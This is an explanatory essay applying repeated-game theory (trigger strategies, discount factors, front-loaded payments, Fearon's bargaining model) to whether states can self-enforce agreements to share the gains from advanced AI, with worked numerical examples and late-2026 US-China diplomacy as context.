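# Patience and time-consistency in repeated bargaining over the gains from advanced AI

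## What is being shared, and why promises must enforce themselves

A few states host the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and much of the income from those systems may stay there. Other states have bargaining power because they have chip factories, large markets, or the ability to start a risky AI programme of their own. This suggests a trade in which the state that earns most of the gains from AI, the *leader*, hands over part of them every year, and another state, the *follower*, cooperates in return.

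No court can force a leader or a follower to keep an agreement to share the gains from advanced AI. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. If the loser then ignores the judgment, the winner can turn only to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both hold vetoes. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists the same two states as the main homes of frontier AI. An agreement therefore lasts only while each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. That depends largely on patience, the weight a government gives to later years, and on time-consistency, whether a government still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes.

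### What there is to share

The gains from advanced AI are the extra output, profit and tax revenue that AI systems bring, along with goods that are harder to price, such as new medicines or better defence against cyberattacks. Nobody knows how large the gains will be. Some economists expect a modest lift to growth, while others think governments should plan for automation that drives very fast growth within a decade. How the gains are shared matters much more if the second group is right.

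Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define benefit sharing as any deliberate effort to bring the economic or social gains from AI to people in other countries sooner or more widely. Markets spread some of these gains on their own. By January 2025, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Only what a leader gives beyond ordinary sales needs an agreement.

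GovAI's typology sorts the ways of sharing by the stage of production at which the leader shares something. A leader can share the resources that go into AI, meaning computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. For instance, it might pay for computing time that engineers in a poorer country use to build a model for local needs. It can also share access to finished systems, through applications, through interfaces that let other software call a model, or through open release. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, is openly released and available worldwide through several cloud platforms. Or the leader can share the financial proceeds, for instance by paying part of its tax revenue from AI companies into a global development fund.

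These forms differ in how easily the leader can take them back. It can stop a cash payment next year and cut off access to an interface in an afternoon, but it cannot take back a model others have copied or a skill foreign engineers have learned.

A second distinction, between sharing benefits and sharing power, applies to all three forms. Benefit sharing makes the recipient better off but hardly changes the balance of power between it and the leader. A yearly cash transfer is the clearest example, and monitored access to an older model is another. Power sharing shifts that balance. The leader would share power by handing over an unmonitored copy of the best model or by giving another state a vote on when the leader may deploy new systems. The distinction is less clear for large sums, because a huge payment that the leader can never reclaim is itself a source of power.

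A state that has received only benefits depends on the leader's goodwill for the next instalment, but one that has received power can do something about a broken promise. A follower that must close its own frontier AI programme under the deal may therefore reject any offer of money alone.

### Why a leader would share at all

Some reasons to share are altruistic. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI income could help them. Poorer countries could also use shared resources to build their own AI industries instead of renting everything from abroad. A leader that gives for these reasons asks for nothing back, so bargaining theory is useful mainly for understanding leaders that want something in return.

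In return for a share, the leader most often wants restraint from its rivals. A state that fears losing a race for advanced AI may take risks with safety to avoid losing. A credible promise of a share makes losing less bad, so the follower may do better by investing less and collecting its payments. The leader can also tie the share to a safety standard. Dennis and colleagues compare this with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. They also cite modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), which found that sharing AI technology itself, rather than the gains from it, can make a race worse, because it narrows the gap and tempts a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

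Leaders also need inputs and partners. The United States could not make its restrictions on chip exports to China work without Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are all part of the supply chain. A leader may also share to win customers, since a country that builds its digital infrastructure on American technology is more likely to keep buying it.

Sharing AI can also improve security, since cyber-defence tools given to a neighbour can stop attacks that would otherwise spread across the border. The United States already gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China, to prevent collisions in orbit. That arrangement needs little enforcing, because the United States gains from each warning whether or not China does anything in return. Enforcement is harder when a payment brings the leader no benefit at the time it is due.

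### Where diplomacy stood in late November 2026

No treaty on the public record obliges one state to pay another a share of what it earns from AI. The existing commitments are voluntary. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its three basic principles. Through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, the US government pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. A later government could drop either commitment.

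The nearest thing to a forum between the two leading states is the AI dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced at their Washington summit in September 2026. The White House promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. China's commerce ministry confirmed that officials had already held a first exchange that month during the two countries' regular trade talks, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments then set the next round for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), and it had not yet taken place as of 24 November.

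The agenda focused far more on AI's dangers than on money. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgment in command. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The dialogue's official remit includes AI's benefits, but neither government has announced anything about how to divide them.

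Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that they agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details or a timetable. Neither promise has a written text or a stated penalty, so any force it has comes from each side's interest in keeping it.

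The United States was moving the other way on resources. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump said after the trip that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. In Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), China's foreign ministry called AI the common wealth of all humanity but named no sum that China would contribute.

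### How a promise can enforce itself

Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could break a commitment to share, leaving any country that had planned around the payments more exposed than if it had never received them. A small example shows when a leading state would keep its commitment.

Suppose the follower makes machines that chip factories need, as the Netherlands does. Each January the leader asks it not to sell them to the leader's rival. The follower gives up those sales, the leader's AI firms earn more, and in December the leader pays the follower a share of the extra income. If the arrangement runs for only one year, it fails, because by December the leader already has what it wanted and gains nothing by paying. The follower expects this in January, so it sells to the rival, and both states end up worse off than under the deal.

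If the same situation recurs every year and each state can see what the other did before, game theorists call it a *repeated game*, and each year is a *round*. The follower can adopt a *trigger strategy*, holding back its machines until the leader misses a payment and selling to everyone from then on. In December the leader must weigh saving one payment against losing the extra income in all later years.

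The arrangement can last only if it has no known final year. If both states knew that it would end in 2040, the leader would not pay and the follower would not cooperate in 2040. The leader would then lose nothing by skipping the 2039 payment, and by the same reasoning the deal would unravel back to its first year.

How much the later years count depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of a payoff's value that remains when it arrives one round later. At 0.9, a payment of 100 next year is worth 90 today, and the same payment in two years is worth 81. At 0.5, they are worth 50 and 25. A patient state has a high discount factor. A government that sees a fair chance each year of the relationship collapsing from unrelated causes has good reason to use a lower one, even if its officials are not short-sighted.

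The leader's patience limits the *depth of sharing*, the amount it hands over each round, because a larger payment makes cheating more tempting and leaves the leader with less to lose afterwards. The follower will not cooperate for less than its cost of cooperating, which sets a minimum payment. For example, if cooperation adds 50 to a leader's income of 100 a round and costs the follower 20, no payment below 20 or above 50 can last, however patient the two are.

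Threats work only if the other side believes them. The follower could threaten to blow up its own factories if the leader misses a payment, but the leader knows the follower would gain nothing by doing so once the payment had been missed. Economists exclude such bluffs by looking for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each state, in which neither state gains by departing from its own strategy, whatever has happened so far, even if someone has already cheated.

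The trigger strategy can meet that standard, provided the leader is patient enough to pay in the first place. After a missed payment, the follower expects no more money, so its best course is to sell to the rival. The leader expects no more cooperation, so it has no reason to pay. Neither gains by abandoning the punishment on its own. An agreement is *self-enforcing* when each party prefers to keep it at every point without an outside enforcer, and strategies of this kind sustain such agreements.

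All of this assumes that the follower notices cheating at once. A missing payment is easy to notice, but a secret sale or a hidden training run is not. The longer the *detection lag*, the time between cheating and the other side's response, the more the cheater gains before punishment starts.

### Two ways a plan comes undone

A government can sign an agreement in good faith and still not want to honour it later. Economists describe two different reasons for this, which people often confuse.

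One reason to break a promise is that circumstances change and keeping it is no longer in the promiser's interest. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes this problem and includes patents among its examples. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to withdraw the protection. Its preferences haven't changed, but the promise was meant to encourage an invention that has now been made.

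Similarly, a leader might promise in 2027 to pay a follower from 2030 if the follower closes its frontier AI laboratories. By 2030 the follower's engineers would have scattered and rebuilding would take years. The leader would already have the closures it wanted, and the follower would have little left to withhold if the leader didn't pay.

The other reason is how the decision-maker weighs the present against the future. Robert Strotz examined this in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). A government might have to pay 20 in 2030 to secure cooperation worth 25 to it in 2031. In 2027 both dates are far off, and the trade looks good. In 2030 the payment is immediate, and a government that strongly favours the present may value the next year's 25 at only 17. It then refuses to pay, although every fact it relied on in 2027 still holds. Economists call this extra weight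 on the current round *present bias*.

Strotz showed that a planner will still want to follow a plan as time passes only if each further year of delay shrinks a payoff by the same proportion, as it does under a constant discount factor. An impatient government can therefore be consistent. With a constant factor of 0.5, it will promise very little, but it won't later change its mind about what it promised.

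The two problems call for different remedies. If the danger is that the follower will have nothing left to withhold, the parties can spread its contribution over instalments, so that the leader always has another one to lose. Instalments help much less when a government overweights the present, because each payment is immediate when it falls due and the reward still comes later. For that problem Strotz turned to advance commitment, which he illustrated with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens came within earshot. A law that transfers the money automatically is a modern equivalent, as long as the next parliament does not change it.

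There are serious arguments for five views on whether sharing can last under these conditions. The first is that if both states are patient enough, the fear of losing future cooperation will sustain even generous sharing. The second is that patience makes the terms harder to agree on, because a split that will last for decades is worth holding out for. The third is that a leader whose advantage becomes permanent will stop needing the follower and stop paying. The fourth is that states should share technology rather than money, because a follower keeps what it has learned after the payments end. The fifth is that states should make binding deals before anyone has won, while every state could still end up as the follower.

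## The view that patient states can keep sharing

Governments deal with each other for decades, and on this view the fear of losing later cooperation is enough to keep the leader sharing the gains. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane made the general argument in 1985, calling the influence of future dealings on present behavior the "shadow of the future". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, cites them for the idea that regular renewals could make such agreements easier, though its model has no renewals.

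Nobody seems to have published a model that derives how much AI income one government can keep paying another from how patient the two are. Some papers come close. *The IAEA Solution* models a self-enforcing pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries, so the leader transfers knowledge rather than income. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include a shared windfall. Rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a winner-takes-all prize pushes them to deploy too early. Splitting the prize equally removes the reason to deploy first, but the paper assumes that the rivals honour the treaty that splits it.

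In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that patience helps firms cooperate. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, and when the more advanced firm outruns what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. More patience widens the range of conditions in which the firms can hold back together and narrows the range in which an all-out race is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China, but their model does not include payments between the players.

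Repetition does not always help states cooperate. Root's (2026) study for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI between the United States and China. In a single round, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, yet each sabotages the other. Root finds that repeated play makes the rivalry less stable. Whether repetition helps therefore depends a lot on what each round offers.

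### One payment against one favour

The baseline game uses the same illustrative numbers as before. In each round, cooperation adds b = 50 to the leader's payoff of 100 and lowers the follower's payoff by k = 20, and the leader can pay the follower s. Both states choose simultaneously, and each sees the other's choice as soon as the round ends.

| | Leader pays s | Leader does not pay |
|---|---|---|
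| Follower cooperates | Leader 150 − s, follower s − 20 | Leader 150, follower −20 |
| Follower does not cooperate | Leader 100 − s, follower s | Leader 100, follower 0 |

A single round is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The leader is better off by s if it doesn't pay, whatever the follower does, and the follower is better off by 20 if it doesn't cooperate, whatever the leader does. They end up with 100 and 0, although a deal at s = 30 would have given them 120 and 10.

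Now the two play without a known final round, and both use the trigger strategy, so any cheating ends the deal for good. The leader's discount factor is δ_L and the follower's is δ_F. To compare keeping the deal with breaking it, we need V, the value today of a gain of 1 in every round from now on. For a player with discount factor δ, V is 1 now plus the same stream starting one round later, so V = 1 + δV, which gives V = 1/(1 − δ). V is 10 when δ is 0.9 and 2 when δ is 0.5.

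Take the leader first. Under the deal it gains 50 − s a round compared with having no deal, for ever. If it cheats, it gets the follower's cooperation free this round, worth 50, and nothing extra afterwards. So it pays only if

(50 − s) / (1 − δ_L) ≥ 50.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ_L gives 50 − s ≥ 50 − 50δ_L, which is the same as **s ≤ δ_L·b**. The leader faces the same choice in every round, so if it doesn't gain by cheating today, it won't gain by cheating in a later round.

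The follower gains s − 20 a round for as long as the deal lasts. If it cheats, it pockets s once without bearing the cost. It cooperates only if

(s − 20) / (1 − δ_F) ≥ s,

and the same rearrangement gives δ_F·s ≥ 20, or **s ≥ k/δ_F**.

A payment can satisfy both states only if the floor is no higher than the cap, that is, k/δ_F ≤ δ_L·b. This rearranges to **δ_L·δ_F ≥ k/b**, where k/b is 20/50 = 0.4 in this example.

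The threat to stop dealing is credible, and no other threat is stronger. The follower cannot push the leader below the 100 it earns alone, and the leader cannot push the follower below 0. Permanent breakdown already leaves them with those payoffs, so the cap and the floor hold for any agreement with a constant payment.

### How much patience buys

When the two states are equally patient, the range of payments that can last widens quickly with patience.

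| Discount factor of both states | Smallest lasting payment | Largest lasting payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.2 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 28.6 | 35 |
| 0.632 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 0.6 | none | none |

If both states have a discount factor of 0.6, no deal holds, because the follower would need at least 33.3 and the leader would pay at most 30. The two states needn't be equally patient, since whether a deal exists depends only on the product of their discount factors. If the leader's is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.8, only a payment of exactly 25 holds. The range of payments that hold depends on each state's patience separately. A less patient leader lowers the maximum, and a less patient follower raises the minimum.

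Governments do not know each other's discount factors. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) criticizes the theory of repeated games because its predictions depend on every player knowing the exact discount factor. One solution is to choose terms that hold across many possible discount factors. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) does something similar for two countries that agree how much sunlight to block to cool the planet. The paper finds the lowest discount factor at which neither country would break the agreement, and the lower that figure, the more stable the agreement. In the example, a payment of 45 needs a discount factor of 0.9, while a payment of 31.6 needs only 0.632. A follower that pushes for the maximum payment therefore gets the least stable agreement.

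Shorter rounds also help. No deal holds between the two states at a yearly discount factor of 0.6 if they settle up once a year. If they settle up every quarter, the equivalent factor is about 0.88 a quarter, and a deal can last with payments worth anywhere between 22.7 and 44 a year. The governments are no more patient than before, but cheating is less attractive because it wins one quarter's gains instead of a year's. This works only if each side can tell within the quarter whether the other has kept the deal.

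### Who performs last

Simultaneous moves are an assumption, and changing it changes whose patience matters.

If the follower cooperates first in each round and the leader pays after seeing it, the follower can no longer take the money and cheat. It will cooperate for any payment above its cost of 20, however impatient it is. The leader compares saving s now with losing 50 − s in every later round, which gives the same cap as before, s ≤ δ_L·b. A deal exists whenever δ_L is at least 0.4.

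If the leader pays first, the follower's discount factor, δ_F, rather than the leader's, must be at least 0.4. The leader will pay up to 50, because the follower would otherwise withhold cooperation in the same round. The follower needs at least 20/δ_F to cooperate as promised once it has been paid, and that amount is within the leader's limit only if δ_F is at least 0.4.

The payments that can be sustained depend considerably on which state performs first. When both states have a discount factor of 0.6, simultaneous moves allow no deal, but payments from 20 to 30 hold if the follower performs first, and payments from 33.3 to 50 hold if the leader does. The state that performs last must earn enough from the relationship not to walk away with the other's contribution.

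Some governments may give the future almost no weight. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) analyzes games in which patient players face others who care only about the current round. The impatient players always do what is best for them in that round, so the patient players can reach only outcomes consistent with that. In the example, a follower with a discount factor of 0 never cooperates under simultaneous moves, but it does cooperate if it performs first and expects to be paid the same year. An arrangement between a leader with stable institutions and a follower whose government may soon fall should therefore put the follower's part first. This is difficult when cooperation continues all year with no clear moment of completion, as with keeping a laboratory closed.

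### When the gains grow

So far each round has been the same size. If AI delivers very fast growth, later rounds will be much bigger, and the leader will have more to lose by cheating today.

Suppose b, k and s all grow at a rate γ per round. A gain of 20 this round becomes 20(1 + γ) next round, which is worth 20δ(1 + γ) today, so δ(1 + γ) replaces δ everywhere in the proof. With a discount factor of 0.8 and growth of 10%, the effective discount factor is 0.88, so the cap rises from 40 to 44 and the floor falls from 25 to 22.7. With growth of 25%, it reaches 1. The value of later rounds then adds up without limit, the formula no longer applies, and any payment between 20 and 50 would hold.

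Some proposals rely on growth in roughly this way. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to share resources before either knows who will dominate. Enforcement would rely partly on "a system of iterated growth", and also on AI tools that help states bind themselves and third parties that enforce the terms.

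However, the calculation treats an extra billion as worth the same to a very rich state as to a poorer one. Economists usually assume that extra income matters less the more one has. A common version is logarithmic utility, under which doubling a state's income halves the value of each further unit. The leader then keeps the deal if

ln(150 − s) ≥ (1 − δ)·ln(150) + δ·ln(100).

Growth does not affect this condition. If the leader's whole income grows by 10% a round, its utility rises by the same amount whether it keeps the deal or breaks it, so the two increases cancel. At a discount factor of 0.8, the cap is about 41.6 whether growth is 0, 10% or 50%. If extra income loses value faster still, so that doubling the leader's income cuts the value of a further unit to a quarter, 10% growth lowers the cap from 42.9 to 40.

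The cancellation is exact only when all of the leader's income grows at the same rate. If AI income starts small and grows to outweigh everything else, the follower's cooperation comes to affect a larger share of the leader's income. Growth then helps sustain sharing even under logarithmic utility, provided the leader still needs that cooperation by then. The effect of growth also depends on how the leader uses the money. A government that wants AI income in order to outspend a military rival may keep valuing each extra billion nearly as much as it grows richer, while one that spends it on household living standards probably won't.

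### Punishments that end

Game theorists call these results *folk theorems* because they knew that patient players could sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game long before anyone published a proof. James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than an equilibrium of the single round, by threatening to return to that equilibrium if anyone deviates. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result to outcomes that give each player more than the worst the others can force on it. With three or more players, their proof needs an extra condition so that those who carry out a punishment can be rewarded for it.

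In the baseline game these two standards are the same, because without a deal the leader gets 100 and the follower gets 0, and neither state can force the other lower. Both theorems therefore imply that any payment strictly between 20 and 50 can last if the states are patient enough, as the proof above showed.

Fudenberg and Maskin's version matters once the follower can do more than stop cooperating. Suppose it could also shut the leader's AI companies out of its market, costing the leader 10 a round. The cap on what the leader would pay would rise from δ_L·50 to δ_L·60, or from 35 to 42 when δ_L = 0.7. But the follower must be willing to carry out the closure, which would hurt its own economy by shutting out useful products.

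If a missed payment ends dealing for ever, the two states together lose gains of 30 a round, so both have reason to forgive and start again. A leader that expects forgiveness has less reason to pay. Dilip Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) suggests a solution. Abreu showed that to find what players can sustain, it is enough to consider the worst credible punishment for each. In many games, that punishment is harsh at first and then lets the offender return to cooperation.

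In the baseline game, one round of penance is enough to sustain the deal. If the leader misses a payment, it pays in the next round while the follower does nothing, and then both return to normal. Suppose s = 30 and the discount factor is 0.9. Keeping the deal is worth 20 a round to the leader, or 200 in total after discounting. Cheating brings 50 now, a loss of 30 next round and 20 a round after that, for a discounted total of 185, so the leader keeps paying. If it did cheat, it would also do the penance, because penance followed by normal dealing is worth 150, while delaying it by a round is worth only 135. The follower has no reason to waive the penance, because it collects 30 for doing nothing. If the follower cheats, it cooperates for one round without pay.

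With s and δ left unspecified, the algebra gives the same cap and floor as under permanent breakdown. So in this game, two states that agree on a short penance can share as much as two that threaten never to deal again, and they can resume their relationship after a lapse.

The folk theorems do not determine which of the many possible outcomes will happen. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* notes that with discounting, the theory typically rules out no behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.9, every payment from 22.2 to 45 can last, but the states still have to agree on one, and never dealing at all is also an equilibrium. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, both racing and holding back are stable at intermediate levels of danger.

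### Paying more at the start

The cap of δ_L·b applies when every payment is the same. If payments differ, the leader can hand over far more at the beginning.

Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and the leader will pay 30 in every round after the first. It then gains 20 a round from the second round on, which is worth 200 when the gains start, or 180 today. The leader loses all of this if it skips the first payment, so it is willing to pay up to 180 in the first round, four times the largest constant payment. The follower still has reason to cooperate in that round, because cheating would save it 20 but lose it later gains worth 90.

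The total is no larger, however. In today's value, 180 followed by 30 a round comes to 450, the same as a constant 45. Any deal must leave the leader with at least 50, because it could take the first round's cooperation without paying and then leave. The large first payment gets money to the follower sooner and makes the later rounds safer. A deal at a constant 45 collapses if the leader's discount factor falls below 0.9, whereas after a large first payment the leader would keep paying 30 unless its discount factor fell below 0.6.

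Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, found this pattern in a much wider class of relationships. One party can commit to the current period's terms and the other can break them, like a worker who might take the wage and then shirk. Promising better terms later gives the worker a reason to behave now. Ray proves that when the temptation to cheat constrains the deal, every efficient arrangement moves, after a finite number of periods, to the terms that are best for the party that could cheat. An employer with more bargaining power therefore benefits from it in the early years, and the later terms are the same whoever was stronger at the start.

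The leader in an AI deal is in the worker's position, because it is the party tempted to take what it has received and not deliver. Ray's result therefore favours large early payments to the follower and smaller later ones, so a follower that wants more should seek it at the beginning. In Ray's model, moving rewards to later years also makes the whole relationship more productive, because the worker can work longer hours as the temptation eases. In the baseline game, cooperation is all or nothing, so only the timing of payments changes. A real follower could vary how much it cooperates, by closing three laboratories instead of one or by extending an export ban to older machines, so a real deal might produce the extra gain.

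But a first payment of 180 is more than the leader's entire AI income of 150 in that round, so the leader would have to borrow or hand over assets. Front-loading also moves the risk from the follower to the leader. If a new government in the follower state abandons the deal in year two, the leader will have paid 180 for one year's cooperation.

*Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes collateral in place of early payment. Each party voluntarily leaves a deposit with a neutral intermediary, which returns it according to a rule fixed in advance. The paper proves that deposits can make cooperation possible in games with a known last round, where it would normally break down from the last round backwards. In the baseline game, a leader that stands to lose a deposit of 30 gains nothing by skipping a final payment of 30, so cooperation holds in the last round and therefore in the earlier ones. The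 paper suggests using sovereign bonds as deposits for climate or trade agreements, with no money passing between the signatories. It concedes that somebody still has to be trusted to follow the refund rule. For a deal between the United States and China, it isn't obvious who that would be.

### How people play the game

Experiments can test whether patient players actually cooperate. In the usual design, two people play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after every round a computer ends the match with a probability that both players know. If the match continues with probability 0.9, a payoff next round counts for 0.9 of the same payoff now, so the continuation probability acts as a discount factor. When the match ends, each player starts another with a new partner.

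*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018) pools raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. People new to the game barely respond to the chance of another round, but they respond much more with experience. For one set of payoffs used in early experiments, the pooled estimates put cooperation at the start of a person's first match at 49% when the chance of another round is about 0.1, and at 62% when it is about 0.9. By the fifteenth match, the figures are 20% and 81%. Only some of the experiments ran that long, and two-thirds of all the choices come from papers that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both co-wrote, although they report that the main results hold without those papers.

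No government will get fifteen tries at a deal over AI, so the first-match figures, where patience makes a difference of about 13 points, may be a better guide to a first agreement than the fifteenth-match figures, which look good for patient states. Diplomats do bring experience from other treaties, but it is unclear how much of it would carry over.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where no equilibrium supports cooperation, it falls to low levels as people gain experience with the game. That is good evidence for the pessimistic half of the proof. If δ_L·δ_F is below k/b, states that start out cooperating will probably stop.

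The optimistic half of this view has less support. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that many people fail to cooperate even when an equilibrium would support it. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating still looks good to a player who is quite unsure what the other will do.

In the baseline game, how confident each side must be that the other will stick to the deal depends on the discount factor and the payment. Suppose the leader believes there is some chance that the follower will stick to the deal, and otherwise expects it to take the first payment and never cooperate. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a payment of 30, the leader should go ahead if it puts that chance above 17%. The follower, with the same doubt about the leader, should go ahead if it puts the chance above 22%. At a discount factor of 0.7 and a payment of 32, the leader needs to be 76% sure and the follower 71%, even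 though the agreement is an equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a payment at the cap of 45, the leader must be certain. If each side sees only a 50% chance that the other will stick to the deal, the lowest common discount factor at which any payment works rises from 0.632 to 0.775.

Talking seems to remove much of this doubt. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 0.8 chance of another round, most of them against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before each match raised that to 84%, and chatting before every round added almost nothing more. The chatbot was an unusually easy partner, since it nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely cheated first, but people who could talk to a human partner before every round cooperated only about 8 percentage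 points less than those who could talk to the chatbot.

The same players kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. Trigger strategies depend on those threats, so a leader that noticed this habit in its follower would be willing to pay less. If it expected the follower to overlook each missed payment with probability one half, the most it would pay at a discount factor of 0.9 would fall from 45 to 40.9. At 0.7 it would fall from 35 to 26.9, below the 28.6 the follower needs, so there would be no deal.

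## The view that patience makes the terms harder to agree

Patience widens the range of payments that two states can sustain. In the baseline game, the range is 25 to 40 when both states have a discount factor of 0.8, and 21.1 to 47.5 when both have a discount factor of 0.95. The leader wants the bottom of the range and the follower wants the top, so more patience also gives them more to disagree about.

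The political scientist James Fearon made this argument in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He was responding to the cooperation theorists of the 1980s, who mostly treated dealings between states as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fearon objected that a prisoner's dilemma has only one way to cooperate, while governments can write a treaty in many ways and disagree about which is best. They have to settle the terms before they can enforce anything.

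### A contest of waiting, then a deal

Fearon's model has two stages. In the first, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both would be better off with either deal than with none, but each prefers a different one. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in, and both go without the gains from cooperation while they wait. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*. Once one state concedes, its rival's preferred deal takes effect and the second stage begins, which is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both states use trigger strategies.

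The second stage works much like the baseline game, except that cheating goes unnoticed for a time Δ, the detection lag. Suppose a state gets z a year from the deal, a while it cheats unnoticed, and loses c a year once cooperation has collapsed. If r is its yearly discount rate (a low r means a high discount factor), it keeps the deal when

rΔ ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z)).

Patience appears only on the left-hand side, so a lower r always makes a deal easier to enforce. A lopsided deal is harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has a smaller z and less to lose by cheating.

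In the first stage, patience has the opposite effect. If the better deal is worth v more a year than the worse one, winning the contest is worth v/r today, which grows without limit as r falls. In the equilibria where the states may wait, each state knows the odds that the other will concede at any moment, but not when it will. Those odds must leave each state indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. So the chance that the rival concedes in the next moment, multiplied by the prize v/r, must equal what the state loses by waiting for that moment. Greater patience raises the prize, so the chance of a concession must fall, and the average wait grows in proportion to 1/r.

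The wait need not be long. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and the states discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63% of the time. With a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives 39%.

Fearon also analyzes a version in which neither state knows how much the other loses without a deal. The state that loses less holds out longer and gets the better terms, and it proves that its losses are small by waiting. Fearon puts the average wait at roughly 1/r, or about ten years at a discount rate of 10%, but his equilibrium seems to imply closer to three years. Ten years is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have conceded, and the deal starts when the less stubborn state concedes. On either figure, halving the discount rate doubles the wait.

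### The wait in the baseline game

Suppose the leader and the follower can choose only between a payment of 25 and one of 40. The leader gains 10 a round if it concedes and 25 if the follower does, while the follower gains 5 if it concedes and 20 if the leader does. Each therefore gains an extra 15 a round if the other concedes. The leader forgoes 10 a round by waiting, so the follower must concede at a rate of 10r/15 a round to keep it indifferent, where r is the discount rate per round. The follower forgoes 5 a round by waiting, so the leader must concede at a rate of 5r/15. The two rates add up to r, so the average wait is 1/r rounds.

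The table also shows what happens if each state demands the best payment for itself that would hold, so the choice is between the two ends of the range.

| Discount factor of both states | Payments that hold | Average wait, 25 or 40 | Average wait, either end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 28.6 to 35 | neither payment holds | 0.8 rounds |
| 0.8 | 25 to 40 | 4.5 rounds | 4.5 rounds |
| 0.9 | 22.2 to 45 | 9.5 rounds | 30 rounds |
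| 0.95 | 21.1 to 47.5 | 19.5 rounds | 145 rounds |

The wait of 145 rounds assumes that neither state can propose a compromise and that neither concedes at the outset, so it is not a forecast. But the last two columns separate two effects of patience. With the terms fixed at 25 or 40, the wait grows only because patient states mind waiting less. In the last column it grows much faster, because the range of enforceable terms also widens.

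Longer waits leave the two states no worse off by their own reckoning, because a patient state loses less from each round of delay. With a choice of 25 or 40, the wait destroys half of the deal's value whether the discount factor is 0.8 or 0.95. But outsiders lose more. If the deal would have slowed an unsafe race to build advanced AI, everyone exposed to that race faces extra years of it.

### Arms control and trade talks

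Fearon's model implies that concerns about cheating will seldom appear in the record of negotiations, because governments that expect a deal to collapse won't bargain over it seriously. He finds this pattern in the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1950s the Soviets refused inspections on their territory, and American officials, above all Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, used the talks mainly to win over public opinion. Serious bargaining came in the 1960s, over things each side could check from outside the other's territory, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which a 1963 treaty banned. Reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles in the SALT I talks, which ended in 1972. The main obstacle in those talks was who would back down over which missiles to count and where to set the limits.

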